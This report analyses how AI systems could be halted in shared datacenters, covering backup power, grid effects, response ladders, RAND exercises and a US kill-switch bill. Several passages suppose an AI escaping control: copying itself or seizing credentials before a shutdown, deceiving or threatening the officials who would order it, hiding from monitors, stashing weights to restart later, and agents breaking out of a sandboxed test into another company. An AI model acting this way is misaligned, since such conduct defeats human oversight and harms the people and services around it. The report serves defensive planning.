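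The usual recommendation is to have a second model ready from another provider. Tairych adds that the replacement should be capable enough to do the same work, and notes that the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act may require some financial firms to diversify their suppliers. The replacement also needs testing, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. A hospital that switched its note-drafting tool to an untested model might get notes with new kinds of errors.

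A second provider may not have enough capacity for everyone who needs to switch. Suppose one model handles 40 percent of all requests and its main rival handles 30 percent. If the first model is shut down and all its users move to the rival, the rival's share rises from 30 to 70 percent, about 2.3 times its normal load. The rival would probably have to ration access, and unless someone had set priorities in advance, a hospital might have to queue with users whose requests are much less urgent. A second model also doesn't help if it runs in the same facility that was shut down, or if the danger comes from a technique that affects both models.

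For the most important services, the safest plan is to keep a way to work without AI. Data Center Frontier recommends deciding beforehand how an application should behave when it cannot get everything it needs, for example by letting people read records but not change them, or by turning off less important functions. A hospital could let doctors type their own notes. A bank could keep processing payments while its AI help desk is closed, as long as the payment system doesn't need the model to approve each transaction.

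The National Audit Office of Estonia examined whether critical services could survive an outage of data connections. The Emergency Response Centre had duplicated its connections so it relied less on one telecommunications company, and since 2025 officials have been able to run the national crisis website from a cloud in Estonia or abroad. But people would still need a working data connection to read the website, and officials could not activate the country's warning sirens centrally without one. The audit was not about AI, but a good way to test any continuity plan is to check every step between the service and the person who needs it.

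### How a deliberate halt would differ

Most of the outages above came without warning, and some destroyed equipment. A government or cloud provider that chose to stop an AI system could first give hospitals and banks time to move their services elsewhere. It could shut down one zone at a time and check for unexpected failures before the next, which would also disrupt the electricity grid less. It could start with one account or model and cut power to a building only if that failed. It could keep rooms with critical systems running, if it knew which ones they were and the law allowed or required an exemption. The machines and data would be undamaged, and the staff would still be available for a restart.

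For these reasons, a well-planned shutdown would probably do less damage than the Gulf and South Korean cases suggest. Published cases are also a biased sample, because major outages attract more attention than successful failovers.

A deliberate halt could be worse than an outage in other ways. Engineers normally end an outage as soon as they can, but a halt might last until someone decides that the AI is safe. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, although no machines needed repair. An outage also tends to affect one provider or region, whereas a halt aimed at a widely deployed model would have to reach every region and cloud at the same time. A customer whose only backup was the same model on another cloud would lose the backup too.

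Giving notice is also risky if the AI could use the time to copy itself or obtain new credentials. The June order reached Anthropic without any apparent warning, and its customers had no time to prepare. A notice period helps only if it is longer than a hospital needs to move its systems and shorter than the AI needs to escape. Hospitals can measure how long a move takes by practising it, but the time an AI needs to escape is much harder to estimate. If it is only minutes, critical services would have to rely on whatever backups were already running when the halt began.

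## Can a datacenter be stopped by cutting its power?

An operator might cut a datacenter's electricity to stop an AI system when there is no time to move bank and hospital services elsewhere, or when the operator no longer trusts the software that runs the site. A computer without power stops, whatever it is running, but engineers design datacenters to keep working when the grid fails, so the result depends on where the power is cut. Colgan and colleagues rank six responses to an out-of-control AI and put disconnection from the grid last, because it is the least precise and the most costly. They consider it a weak backstop even as a last resort.

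### From the grid to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large datacenter over a high-voltage transmission line. In the five-building campus that Ghosh and Sadi use as an example, a substation lowers the voltage from 345,000 volts to 34,500, and equipment at each building lowers it again to 480. Switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, connects the building to either the grid or its backup generators.

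The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has batteries that take over immediately if the grid falters. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes two common arrangements. In one, each large UPS supports 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment. In the other, many small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts sit in the racks beside the servers. Distribution units divide the power into circuits that feed the racks, and converters inside each rack lower the voltage to the level the chips need.

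How many customers one large UPS serves depends on the kind of rack it powers. According to Mughees and colleagues, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. A UPS of 2 to 5 megawatts can support only 10 to 25 of these racks at 200 kilowatts each, and they may all be used for one training run. The same UPS could support 200 to 500 ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each, which might hold the servers of dozens of companies.

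| Where someone cuts the power | Who can usually do it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or substation | Utility, sometimes on the grid operator's instructions | Everything, on batteries and then generators |
| Building's main switchgear | Datacenter owner | Everything, unless the owner also stops the generators |
| Output of a large UPS | Datacenter owner | Everything that this UPS does not support |
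| Circuit to a rack | Datacenter owner, sometimes the tenant | Other racks, and any server with a second supply |
| One server | Whoever manages the server | Everything else |

Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so an operator has to switch off both circuits to stop them. If the racks contain their own batteries, the servers may run for a few minutes after the circuits lose power.

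### Why a site can outlast the grid

UPS batteries typically last about 5 to 15 minutes at full load. That is long enough because diesel generators usually start and take over in less than a minute. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or two, and regular deliveries can keep the generators running for much longer. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel, whose momentum generates electricity for the few seconds the diesel engine takes to start.

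Suppose a utility cuts power at noon on Monday to a datacenter with 48 hours of generator fuel. Batteries take over immediately, and the generators are carrying the load by 12:01. Without a fuel delivery, the computers and any AI agent running on them continue without interruption until around noon on Wednesday.

Mughees and colleagues simulated the first moments of such a transfer at a 2-gigawatt campus. Demand on the grid fell by 1.976 gigawatts, while the campus's computers kept drawing 1.947 gigawatts from the UPS. In July 2024, after a fault on a Northern Virginia power line, datacenters using about 1,260 megawatts left the grid and stayed off it for hours. Their owners told NERC that they had switched to backup power.

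Cutting grid power to a shared datacenter can make critical services less safe without stopping the AI. If the datacenter hosts both a hospital's records and a chatbot, both keep running on backup generators, but a generator fault could now take the records offline.

A datacenter campus used only for training might be easier to stop by cutting its power. A training run can resume from a checkpoint, so the developer may decide that full backup power isn't worth the cost. Without generators, the computers would stop when the batteries ran out. Full backup is more likely to be worth the cost for a service that answers the public's requests.

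More sites are also generating their own electricity continuously, not only in emergencies. A grid connection can take seven to ten years, whereas an on-site gas plant takes one or two, according to Mughees and colleagues. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a Utah campus where Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators, more than the city of Austin's entire demand. If such a campus has no grid connection, the local electric utility can't cut its power. The gas supplier could close a valve, but other customers might depend on the same pipeline.

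Who owns the plant also matters. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired plants to power one Meta datacenter. A utility that owns both the plants and the lines can disconnect the datacenter, but it would still have to deal with any backup generators on the site.

### Emergency power-off buttons and abrupt cuts

Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, usually under a cover near an exit, to protect people from fire and electrocution. Pressing it opens the breakers that feed the room's computers. It also disconnects the UPS and its batteries, so they cannot keep the computers running, and normally stops the room's cooling and ventilation.

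An emergency power-off button works almost instantly and doesn't depend on the scheduler or any other software that an AI might have compromised. But it typically covers only one room, so replicas in the next room keep running. Someone also has to be there to press it, unless the owner has installed a remote control. Many datacenters have no such button, partly because an accidental press can stop thousands of machines. American electrical rules allow simpler wiring in computer rooms that have one, but designers can leave it out if they follow the ordinary wiring rules.

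If a datacenter has no button that cuts power to the whole room, its owner can open the breakers on the output side of each UPS, along with any bypass that carries power around it. This disconnects the servers from the batteries and generators. One advantage over a room-wide button is that the cooling, lighting and door locks can stay on.

The main harm from an abrupt power cut is lost or inconsistent data. Most equipment survives, but drives and power supplies that have run for years sometimes fail when staff turn them back on. Starting every machine at once can also overload the circuits, so staff usually restart them in groups.

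Cooling is a bigger worry when the chips keep running. Ghosh and Sadi recommend moving only the computers to the UPS during a brief voltage dip and leaving the cooling on the grid, which reduces the sudden loss of demand. That works if the grid recovers at once. If a utility disconnected the whole site, the computers would keep running without cooling, at least until the generators started. A 200-kilowatt rack gives off about as much heat as 100 2-kilowatt room heaters. Chips slow down and eventually switch themselves off when they get too hot, but letting a hall overheat would be a poor way to stop an AI because it would affect every tenant in the hall and could damage their machines.

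### How many other machines share the circuit

An operator with a good list of target nodes might try to cut only the circuits that feed them. Whether this spares other customers depends on how many nodes each circuit feeds and where the scheduler has placed the target workload.

As an illustration, suppose a mixed facility has 10,000 nodes, 5 percent of which run the target AI. Each circuit feeds 20 nodes. If the target's nodes are scattered at random, the chance that any one node is not running the target is 0.95, and the chance that none of the 20 on a circuit is running it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. The other 64 percent of circuits feed at least one target node:

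*Share of circuits feeding the target = 1 − (1 − share of nodes running the target)<sup>nodes per circuit</sup>*

Cutting those circuits would turn off about 6,400 nodes to stop 500. If the target's nodes were grouped together instead, they would fill 25 of the 500 circuits, or 5 percent, and cutting those 25 would turn off no other nodes.

| Nodes per circuit, with the target scattered | Circuits feeding the target | Other nodes that lose power |
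|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None |
| 4 | 19% | About 1,350 |
| 20 | 64% | About 5,900 |
| 100 | 99% | About 9,400 |

These numbers are invented, and few real workloads would be scattered completely at random. The nodes in a large training run exchange data constantly, so schedulers tend to place them close together. Replicas of a deployed model don't need to be as close, and an operator may spread them out so that one electrical fault cannot stop many at once. Cutting circuits is therefore likely to be more precise for training than for inference. On a training campus where 95 percent of 10,000 nodes belong to the target run, cutting every circuit would turn off only 500 other nodes.

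In a cloud region, switching off individual servers through their management computers would be much more precise than cutting circuits, if those computers still respond to the operator's commands. If they do not, staff can unplug the right servers by hand, which is slow but equally precise.

### What a sudden loss does to the grid

Disconnecting a very large datacenter can also cause problems for the grid, which has to match supply and demand continuously. When the datacenter's demand drops, power plants briefly produce too much electricity. Their generators speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

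Mughees and colleagues give an approximate formula for how quickly the frequency starts to rise:

*Initial rise in Hz per second = lost demand × 60 ÷ (2 × H × total generating capacity)*

Here H is the grid's inertia, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in its spinning generators could supply their full output. In their example, a grid with about 30 gigawatts of generators and an H of 4 seconds suddenly loses 1.976 gigawatts of demand. The frequency starts to rise at 1.976 × 60 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.49 Hz per second. Power plants' automatic controls would respond within seconds, but at that rate the frequency would pass 61 Hz in about two seconds if nothing slowed it. The grid covering the eastern United States is many times larger, so the same loss would have a much smaller effect there.

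Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of datacenters, has provided two real examples. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many datacenters had controls that counted such dips and, after three within a minute, typically switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, most of it at the third dip, and the grid's frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz.

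Accounts differ on how serious this was. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, although operators had to bring the voltage down. Reuters' *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) called it a near miss, in which the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion Energy reduced power plants' output to avoid cascading outages.

The second event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on another 230,000-volt line (Wharton, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, 2026). Within half a minute, datacenters drawing 2,970 megawatts had disconnected from the grid. The voltage rose so much that another 1,099 megawatts disconnected about a minute later. PJM put the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of its total demand and the largest such event in PJM's history. Early press reports had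 put the loss at just over 3,000 megawatts.

Grid frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM said that its control room lowered generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and that the grid suffered no significant reliability problems. The datacenters returned to the grid within 30 minutes. However, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported flickering lights in Northern Virginia and voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

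In these events, the datacenters' own controls moved them to backup power, so their computers could keep running. A deliberate shutdown of the same size would affect the grid in much the same way. The AI campus Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts, about five-sixths of the 2024 loss. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would exceed that loss by half if it reaches its projected 2,263 megawatts. Shutting down campuses like these would interrupt the fewest other computing customers but would be the most likely to disturb the grid. Shutting down one model's servers in a cloud region usually carries much less electrical risk.

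The second wave in 2026 is especially relevant to mixed facilities. An abrupt shutdown of one AI campus could raise the voltage enough to push neighbouring datacenters, including some that host services for banks or hospitals, onto backup power. Those services should continue, but only if the batteries and generators work.

Stopping the software can also disrupt the grid. An idle training cluster draws only 20 to 25 percent of its full power, so an operator who cancelled a training run at a 1,000-megawatt site could remove 750 to 800 megawatts of demand within seconds without opening a breaker.

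### Stopping a large site in stages

Before shutting down a large site, its operator should tell the grid operator how much demand will disappear and when. The grid operator can then turn down power plants and adjust the equipment that controls voltage. This could be difficult to arrange quickly without a procedure agreed beforehand. Spotlight PA (2026) quotes an expert who complained that datacenters and grid operators have no dedicated coordination.

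Next, the operator could lower the site's demand in steps. Reducing it by 1,200 megawatts over half an hour would average 40 megawatts a minute. Mughees and colleagues report that a fast gas plant can change its output by 20 to 60 megawatts a minute, so even one plant might keep pace if it were large enough. A grid like PJM's has many plants and could follow a faster reduction, but the right pace would also depend on local lines and voltage.

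Half an hour could be too long if an AI is trying to copy itself. The operator could first cut the AI's outside network connections and revoke its credentials, then stop the nodes it is using, and then turn off the rest of the site gradually. If the target is a single training run that fills the campus, stopping it at once would remove almost all of the campus's power demand. The operator could instead lower the chips' power limits step by step, as the software in the Phoenix trial did over 15 minutes, but the run would continue slowly in the meantime. The operator would have to decide whether a few more minutes of training were more dangerous than a sudden drop in demand.

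Special equipment could make a sudden drop in demand safer. Ghosh and Sadi propose large resistors at the substation that would absorb part of the surplus power for 0.25 to 0.85 seconds. In one of their simulations, 500 megawatts of computing demand switches from the grid to batteries, and the resistors absorb up to 250 megawatts, which gives the generators time to adjust. The idea is promising, but they tested it only in simulation, on a small grid.

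Reconnecting needs similar care. After the 2024 event, NERC warned that large customers can cause new problems if they all return at once, and recommended that their agreements with grid operators limit how fast they reconnect. After a deliberate shutdown, a gradual return would also give staff time to check that the AI had not restarted along with everything else.

### Rules for cutting off large customers

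Grid operators already have some authority to make large datacenters use less electricity. The clearest example is Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in 2025. It applies mainly in the area served by ERCOT, which handles about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand.

The law's mandatory cuts cover non-critical customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Butler Snow. Older sites are exempt. The cuts apply during "firm load shed", when a shortage is so severe that the grid operator, ERCOT, orders utilities to disconnect customers whose supply is normally guaranteed. Before a new site connects, it must have equipment that lets ERCOT cut its demand directly (Bracewell, 2025). The utility and the customer are supposed to coordinate their response.

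The law exempts "critical load industrial customers" and "critical natural gas facilities". Neither category seems to cover a datacenter just because it hosts a hospital's records. The exemption also applies to a customer's whole site, not to particular workloads inside it. ERCOT could therefore reduce power to a mixed datacenter without knowing which tenants were critical, and its owner would have to decide how to divide the remaining power.

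In Texas, large customers must tell their utility about on-site backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand but cannot export power to the grid, according to COMPASS (2025), from the University of Texas. The utility passes this information to ERCOT. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, once ERCOT has used nearly all the other resources available on the market, it can have the utility require these customers either to run their generators or to reduce their demand. Emissions limits still apply.

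That choice makes sense in a power shortage, because either response frees electricity for other customers. In an AI emergency, however, an operator could comply fully with the order by switching to generators, and the computers would keep running. The disclosures might still help by showing which sites could keep running through a disconnection.

Texas's rules may even make datacenters harder to stop from outside. In one of the first major tests of the law, the state's utility commission allowed a datacenter to share a site with a power plant on conditions that ERCOT had proposed. According to Utility Dive, Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that such arrangements now essentially require full backup capacity. Texas also requires datacenters to stay connected through brief disturbances, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports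 that the grid operator could order datacenters to disconnect if they fail to meet this requirement. The requirement should prevent some accidental disconnections like the ones in Virginia, but it doesn't limit how long a site can run on its own power.

Recent measures in PJM's territory also rely on backup power. On 14 July 2026, ahead of hot weather, the US Department of Energy authorised PJM to order backup generators to run as a last resort, either during the most severe level of grid emergency or just before declaring one. The stated purpose was to prevent blackouts (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather*, 2026). A datacenter that switched to its generators under this order would help the grid while its AI workloads continued.

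On 16 July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. Requirements for these sites to stay connected during voltage and frequency disturbances should follow in 2027. According to Wharton, NERC's draft rules would require the owners and operators of sites of at least 50 megawatts to register if they connect at 100,000 volts or more. In an emergency, this register could save hours spent finding out whom to call about a training campus. It would miss many smaller sites that can run a trained model, since a single server with eight GPUs draws only about 10 kilowatts.

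Newer connection agreements may come closer to allowing a selective halt. Some very large customers can connect sooner if they give the grid operator an enforceable right to reduce their supply when the grid is under stress. Mughees and colleagues argue that these reductions must be automatic and verifiable, and that the datacenter must be able to cut less important computing without harming essential services. To do that, the owner has to sort workloads into blocks and practise turning some of them off. If one block contained only AI, the same controls could stop it while the hospital's servers stayed on. The agreement would have to require the AI computers to shut down, though, rather than switch to generators.

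## What do emergency shutdown plans and laws assume?

Controls that can switch off one block of AI servers help in an emergency only if someone has the authority to order their use, knows which block to choose and can reach the person who operates them. Since 2025, researchers have published several emergency plans, and American lawmakers have introduced bills to create that authority. The most detailed bill assumes that the company offering the AI can stop it. This assumption is reasonable when the developer runs the model itself, but much less so when a copy runs on rented machines that another firm controls.

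### A ladder with six steps

Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University in October 2026, ranked the responses to an out-of-control AI from most to least precise. Their ranking does not include the effects on other customers, so the last column here is an inference.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail | Likely effect on others in a mixed facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm running the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | None |
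| Disconnect the AI voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about | Small, unless they share an account |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | Services that use the model lose it |
| Shut down the facility | Datacenter operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Everyone loses service |
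| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation owner | One missed connection is enough for the AI | Everyone loses outside connections |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or the AI uses computers abroad | Everyone depends on backup power |

Cutting grid power makes sense only if the earlier steps fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen: the developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, the developer might be unable to act, the AI might have taken over the company's credentials and monitoring, or the people in charge might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable AI could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, so the researchers don't regard several failures at once as an unlikely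 coincidence.

The main example is the mid-sized firm's agent described earlier, which runs in leased space at a colocation facility, beyond the control of the original model's developer. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. If the firm and the building's owner don't act voluntarily, officials would need a court order, which takes time.

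The ladder skips a useful step between shutting down a model and shutting down a facility. The building's owner could cut the circuits to the racks that the firm leases, or a cloud provider could stop one tenant's virtual machines. In this example, either action would probably be better than anything on the ladder, because it could stop the agent without interrupting a bank in the next row. Someone would still have to convince the owner that the attacks came from the firm's machines, and the owner might want to check that the lease allowed the cut.

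Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous AI because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a much worse emergency. They placed it on identifiable hardware because cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that could move to other computers faster than anyone could find it.

### Plans based on the kind of incident

Feldgoise and colleagues group the possible responses by level, from chips and buildings to software and communications, without putting them in a fixed order. They point out that every level has both precise and blunt options. An official planning a shutdown would first work out where the incident is coming from, then find the least disruptive measure that would stop it, contact whoever controls that measure, and decide how to verify the result.

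This approach suits mixed facilities better than a ladder, because the level of a response doesn't reliably indicate how many people it affects. Blocking one network address interrupts far fewer people than shutting down a model with millions of users. However, the approach requires information that officials often lack. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. A refinery's owner knows where the dangerous process is and controls the equipment that stops it, but in a cloud region, the developer, the cloud provider and the tenant may each have only part of this information.

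Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends different responses depending on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental loss of control, the trouble comes from how systems interact, as when many AI agents react to one another faster than people can follow. Automatic circuit breakers, modelled on those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, suit these cases because separating the systems stops the problem. An adversarial AI adapts to each response, so people should authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

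Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of response into three classes:

| Class | Against an adversarial AI | For an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying it computing, international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network divisions, limits on computing |
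| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns in many countries at once, separating infrastructure across borders |

Class 0 is meant for incidents that do not justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, but it allows measures that disrupt an entire datacenter. Allowing this makes sense if the datacenter is used only to train AI. If it also hosts a hospital's records, a Class 0 response could do more harm than some Class 1 responses. An authority using this scheme would therefore need to know what else the datacenter hosts before deciding how serious a shutdown is.

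Gruetzemacher also expects few incidents to require shutting down just two or three datacenters. An AI that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many, so the response would go from shutting down one building to shutting down whole cloud regions or networks. If the developer already serves the model from many regions, the response might start at that larger scale.

The circuit breakers should fail safe, meaning that they disconnect the system if they are compromised. That could be dangerous if one breaker covers a whole shared datacenter, because a fault or a hacker could then take a hospital offline. Fitting breakers only to the AI's own nodes or network links would avoid most of this risk.

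Gruetzemacher pays more attention than most to what happens after the halt. Lifting restrictions before the threat has gone would leave everyone facing it again. An adversarial AI might have hidden its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the restrictions end. Systems should therefore restart in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. At a mixed facility, this could prolong the outage for tenants who had nothing to do with the AI.

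Class 2 measures could affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies. Gruetzemacher wants governments to invest in backup supplies of food, medicine and power beforehand, partly because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the harm would be manageable. Likewise, an official can shut down a single datacenter sooner if they know that every hospital that relies on it has a tested backup elsewhere.

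A separate 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, by Michael Vermeer, examined last-resort options for stopping an AI that had spread around the world. Gruetzemacher describes three:

- A specialised AI could hunt down the rogue AI, or multiply until it used up the computing that the rogue AI needed. Vermeer was unsure that the second method would work.
- Governments could shut down the internet. Vermeer considered a complete global shutdown particularly difficult.
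- A nuclear explosion at high altitude could produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics over a wide area.

These options are for when a selective halt is no longer possible. None of them distinguishes between a chatbot and a hospital's systems in the same building, which is a good reason to prepare for a selective halt in advance.

Any plan also needs a threshold for using it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), another group of RAND researchers, found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that AI companies' published safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers agree on escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report incidents. They also warn that containment may fail if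 an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

### What officials wanted in RAND's exercises

Exercises can reveal gaps in written emergency plans. Over two months from spring 2025, RAND ran four exercises in which participants advised the American president during a simulated attack by rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that each group had 11 to 14 members. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The last group consisted entirely of officials.

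Participants in each two-hour exercise played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who discuss a crisis before the president decides what to do. In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

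The first half was difficult because the best response depended on the attacker. If it was China, participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They therefore looked for measures that would be worthwhile in either case, such as isolating datacenters that might be compromised. Isolation is probably right for a training campus, but at a mixed facility it could cut off hospitals and banks, with no benefit if the attack had come from somewhere else.

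In all four exercises, participants asked how to shut down particular "cyber-physical" systems without shutting them all down. These are computer-controlled machines, such as robots and water pumps, rather than AI workloads in datacenters, but the obstacles are much the same. Participants believed the government would need to know which systems were in use, which were most at risk and which companies could switch them off. Some thought the switches would have to be physically built in, because a compromised machine might ignore a software command.

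Participants had no ready list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. An official can learn from such a list that health care is critical, but not which datacenter holds a particular hospital's records. Participants also wanted estimates of the economic and social effects of their emergency measures before using them.

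In the second half, participants considered attacking the AI with measures ranging from isolating one infected datacenter to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a secure way to communicate. This is a problem for any plan that relies on an official calling a datacenter operator. The operator would also need a way to tell a genuine shutdown order from one the AI had forged.

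The games are mainly useful as evidence of what experienced people think the government lacks. There were only four, they were short, and the attack was scripted, so they cannot show how a real shutdown would turn out. The groups largely agreed on what was lacking, and all four judged the government's ability to shut down selected systems to be poor.

### Technically simple, legally slow

Researchers appear to disagree about how hard it is to shut down AI in a datacenter. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call a shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI is confined to datacenters, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's power fast enough if an emergency happened tomorrow.

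The two papers mostly address different questions. Barnett and colleagues ask what is technically required to stop AI once someone has decided to. Colgan and colleagues ask what American officials could do under existing law, particularly if private companies refused to help. They concentrate on electricity and leave out controls on the model itself.

Stopping a dangerous training run can be technically simple but legally uncertain. If the run occupies an entire campus that its developer owns, the developer can stop it with a scheduler command or by opening breakers. If the developer refuses, a federal official might ask the local electric utility to cut power, but the utility could reasonably ask which law allows it to disconnect a paying customer. A court could settle the question, but perhaps not until the training run had finished.

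They also agree that an AI would be much harder to stop once it had spread widely or could quickly move elsewhere.

The remaining difference is over how often an AI will be confined to places that someone can find and is willing to switch off. This is less likely for a deployed model than for a training run, because copies of the model can be on many companies' machines. In a mixed facility, the owner's willingness also depends on the other tenants. Opening the breakers is no harder when the building also holds a hospital's records, but the owner then has a good reason to wait for a court.

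Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a partial counterexample. The government got both models switched off without intervening at a datacenter, because the order went to the developer, which controlled access to the models and complied.

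That order also shows the drawbacks of using a law written for another purpose. Because Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, an export control aimed at foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it or by what standard.

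### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a framework of that kind. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it must be reintroduced.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a company to act.

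**Who would receive the order.** The bill covers a company that runs a very large AI system, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. Developing the system must have taken computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. If a GPU cost $2.50 an hour to rent, that threshold would equal 40 million GPU-hours, or about 104 days on 16,000 GPUs. CISA would have to review both definitions every year.

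These thresholds would cover the leading developers. A cloud provider that sells access to a developer's model might also qualify if it earned enough from the model, but a company that only rents out space and power would not. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would almost certainly earn too little to qualify, and an order to the developer would achieve nothing. So the bill would miss the case they consider most suitable for a shutdown order.

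The AI kill switch bill would probably not cover open-weight models either. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu says the bill as written would not affect them. The developer of such a model could shut down its own service, but not the copies other people had downloaded.

The bill is also clearer about inference than about training. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It is unclear whether an unreleased model still in training would count as a covered system, even if its developer were a covered company. Officials might therefore be unable to order the developer to stop a training run, even though a run on a dedicated campus may be the easiest AI workload to isolate.

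**What would trigger it.** The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these had occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the AI down
- unintended behaviour by the AI that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
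- a loss of control, meaning that the AI was pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The third trigger on this list has no minimum level of harm, so an AI that hid a trivial mistake from a monitor could technically qualify. But the list covers only incidents that have already happened. If engineers had strong evidence that a model was about to escape, but it had not yet hidden anything or pursued an unintended goal, the Secretary would have to wait or ask the company to act voluntarily.

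The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible because developers test models by provoking them to misbehave, and an emergency order after every successful test would discourage testing. But it is unclear whether the exclusion covers the incident that the bill's supporters cite most, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July after escaping from a sandboxed test. A company in that position could argue that the break-in was part of structured testing, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which favours the government, but it does not define other structured testing.

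A company would have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. When writing the detailed rules, CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, including slowing the model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These measures are much closer to a selective halt than to cutting a building's power.

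Switching to an earlier version of the model could especially help a hospital that uses it to draft notes, if the hospital had tested that version and it did not have the same defect.

The bill would require CISA to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, but the provision on emergency orders has no matching requirement. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A Secretary could well also consider how much harm the order itself would do to bystanders, but the bill does not clearly require it. Adding a sentence that did would be an easy improvement.

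The bill does not mention other tenants in a datacenter, but this omission matters less because a developer can usually stop its own model without turning off anyone else's machines. The model's users are the most exposed. The developer would have to notify them of the order as far as practicable and explain how it might affect them. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the notice might arrive after the model had stopped.

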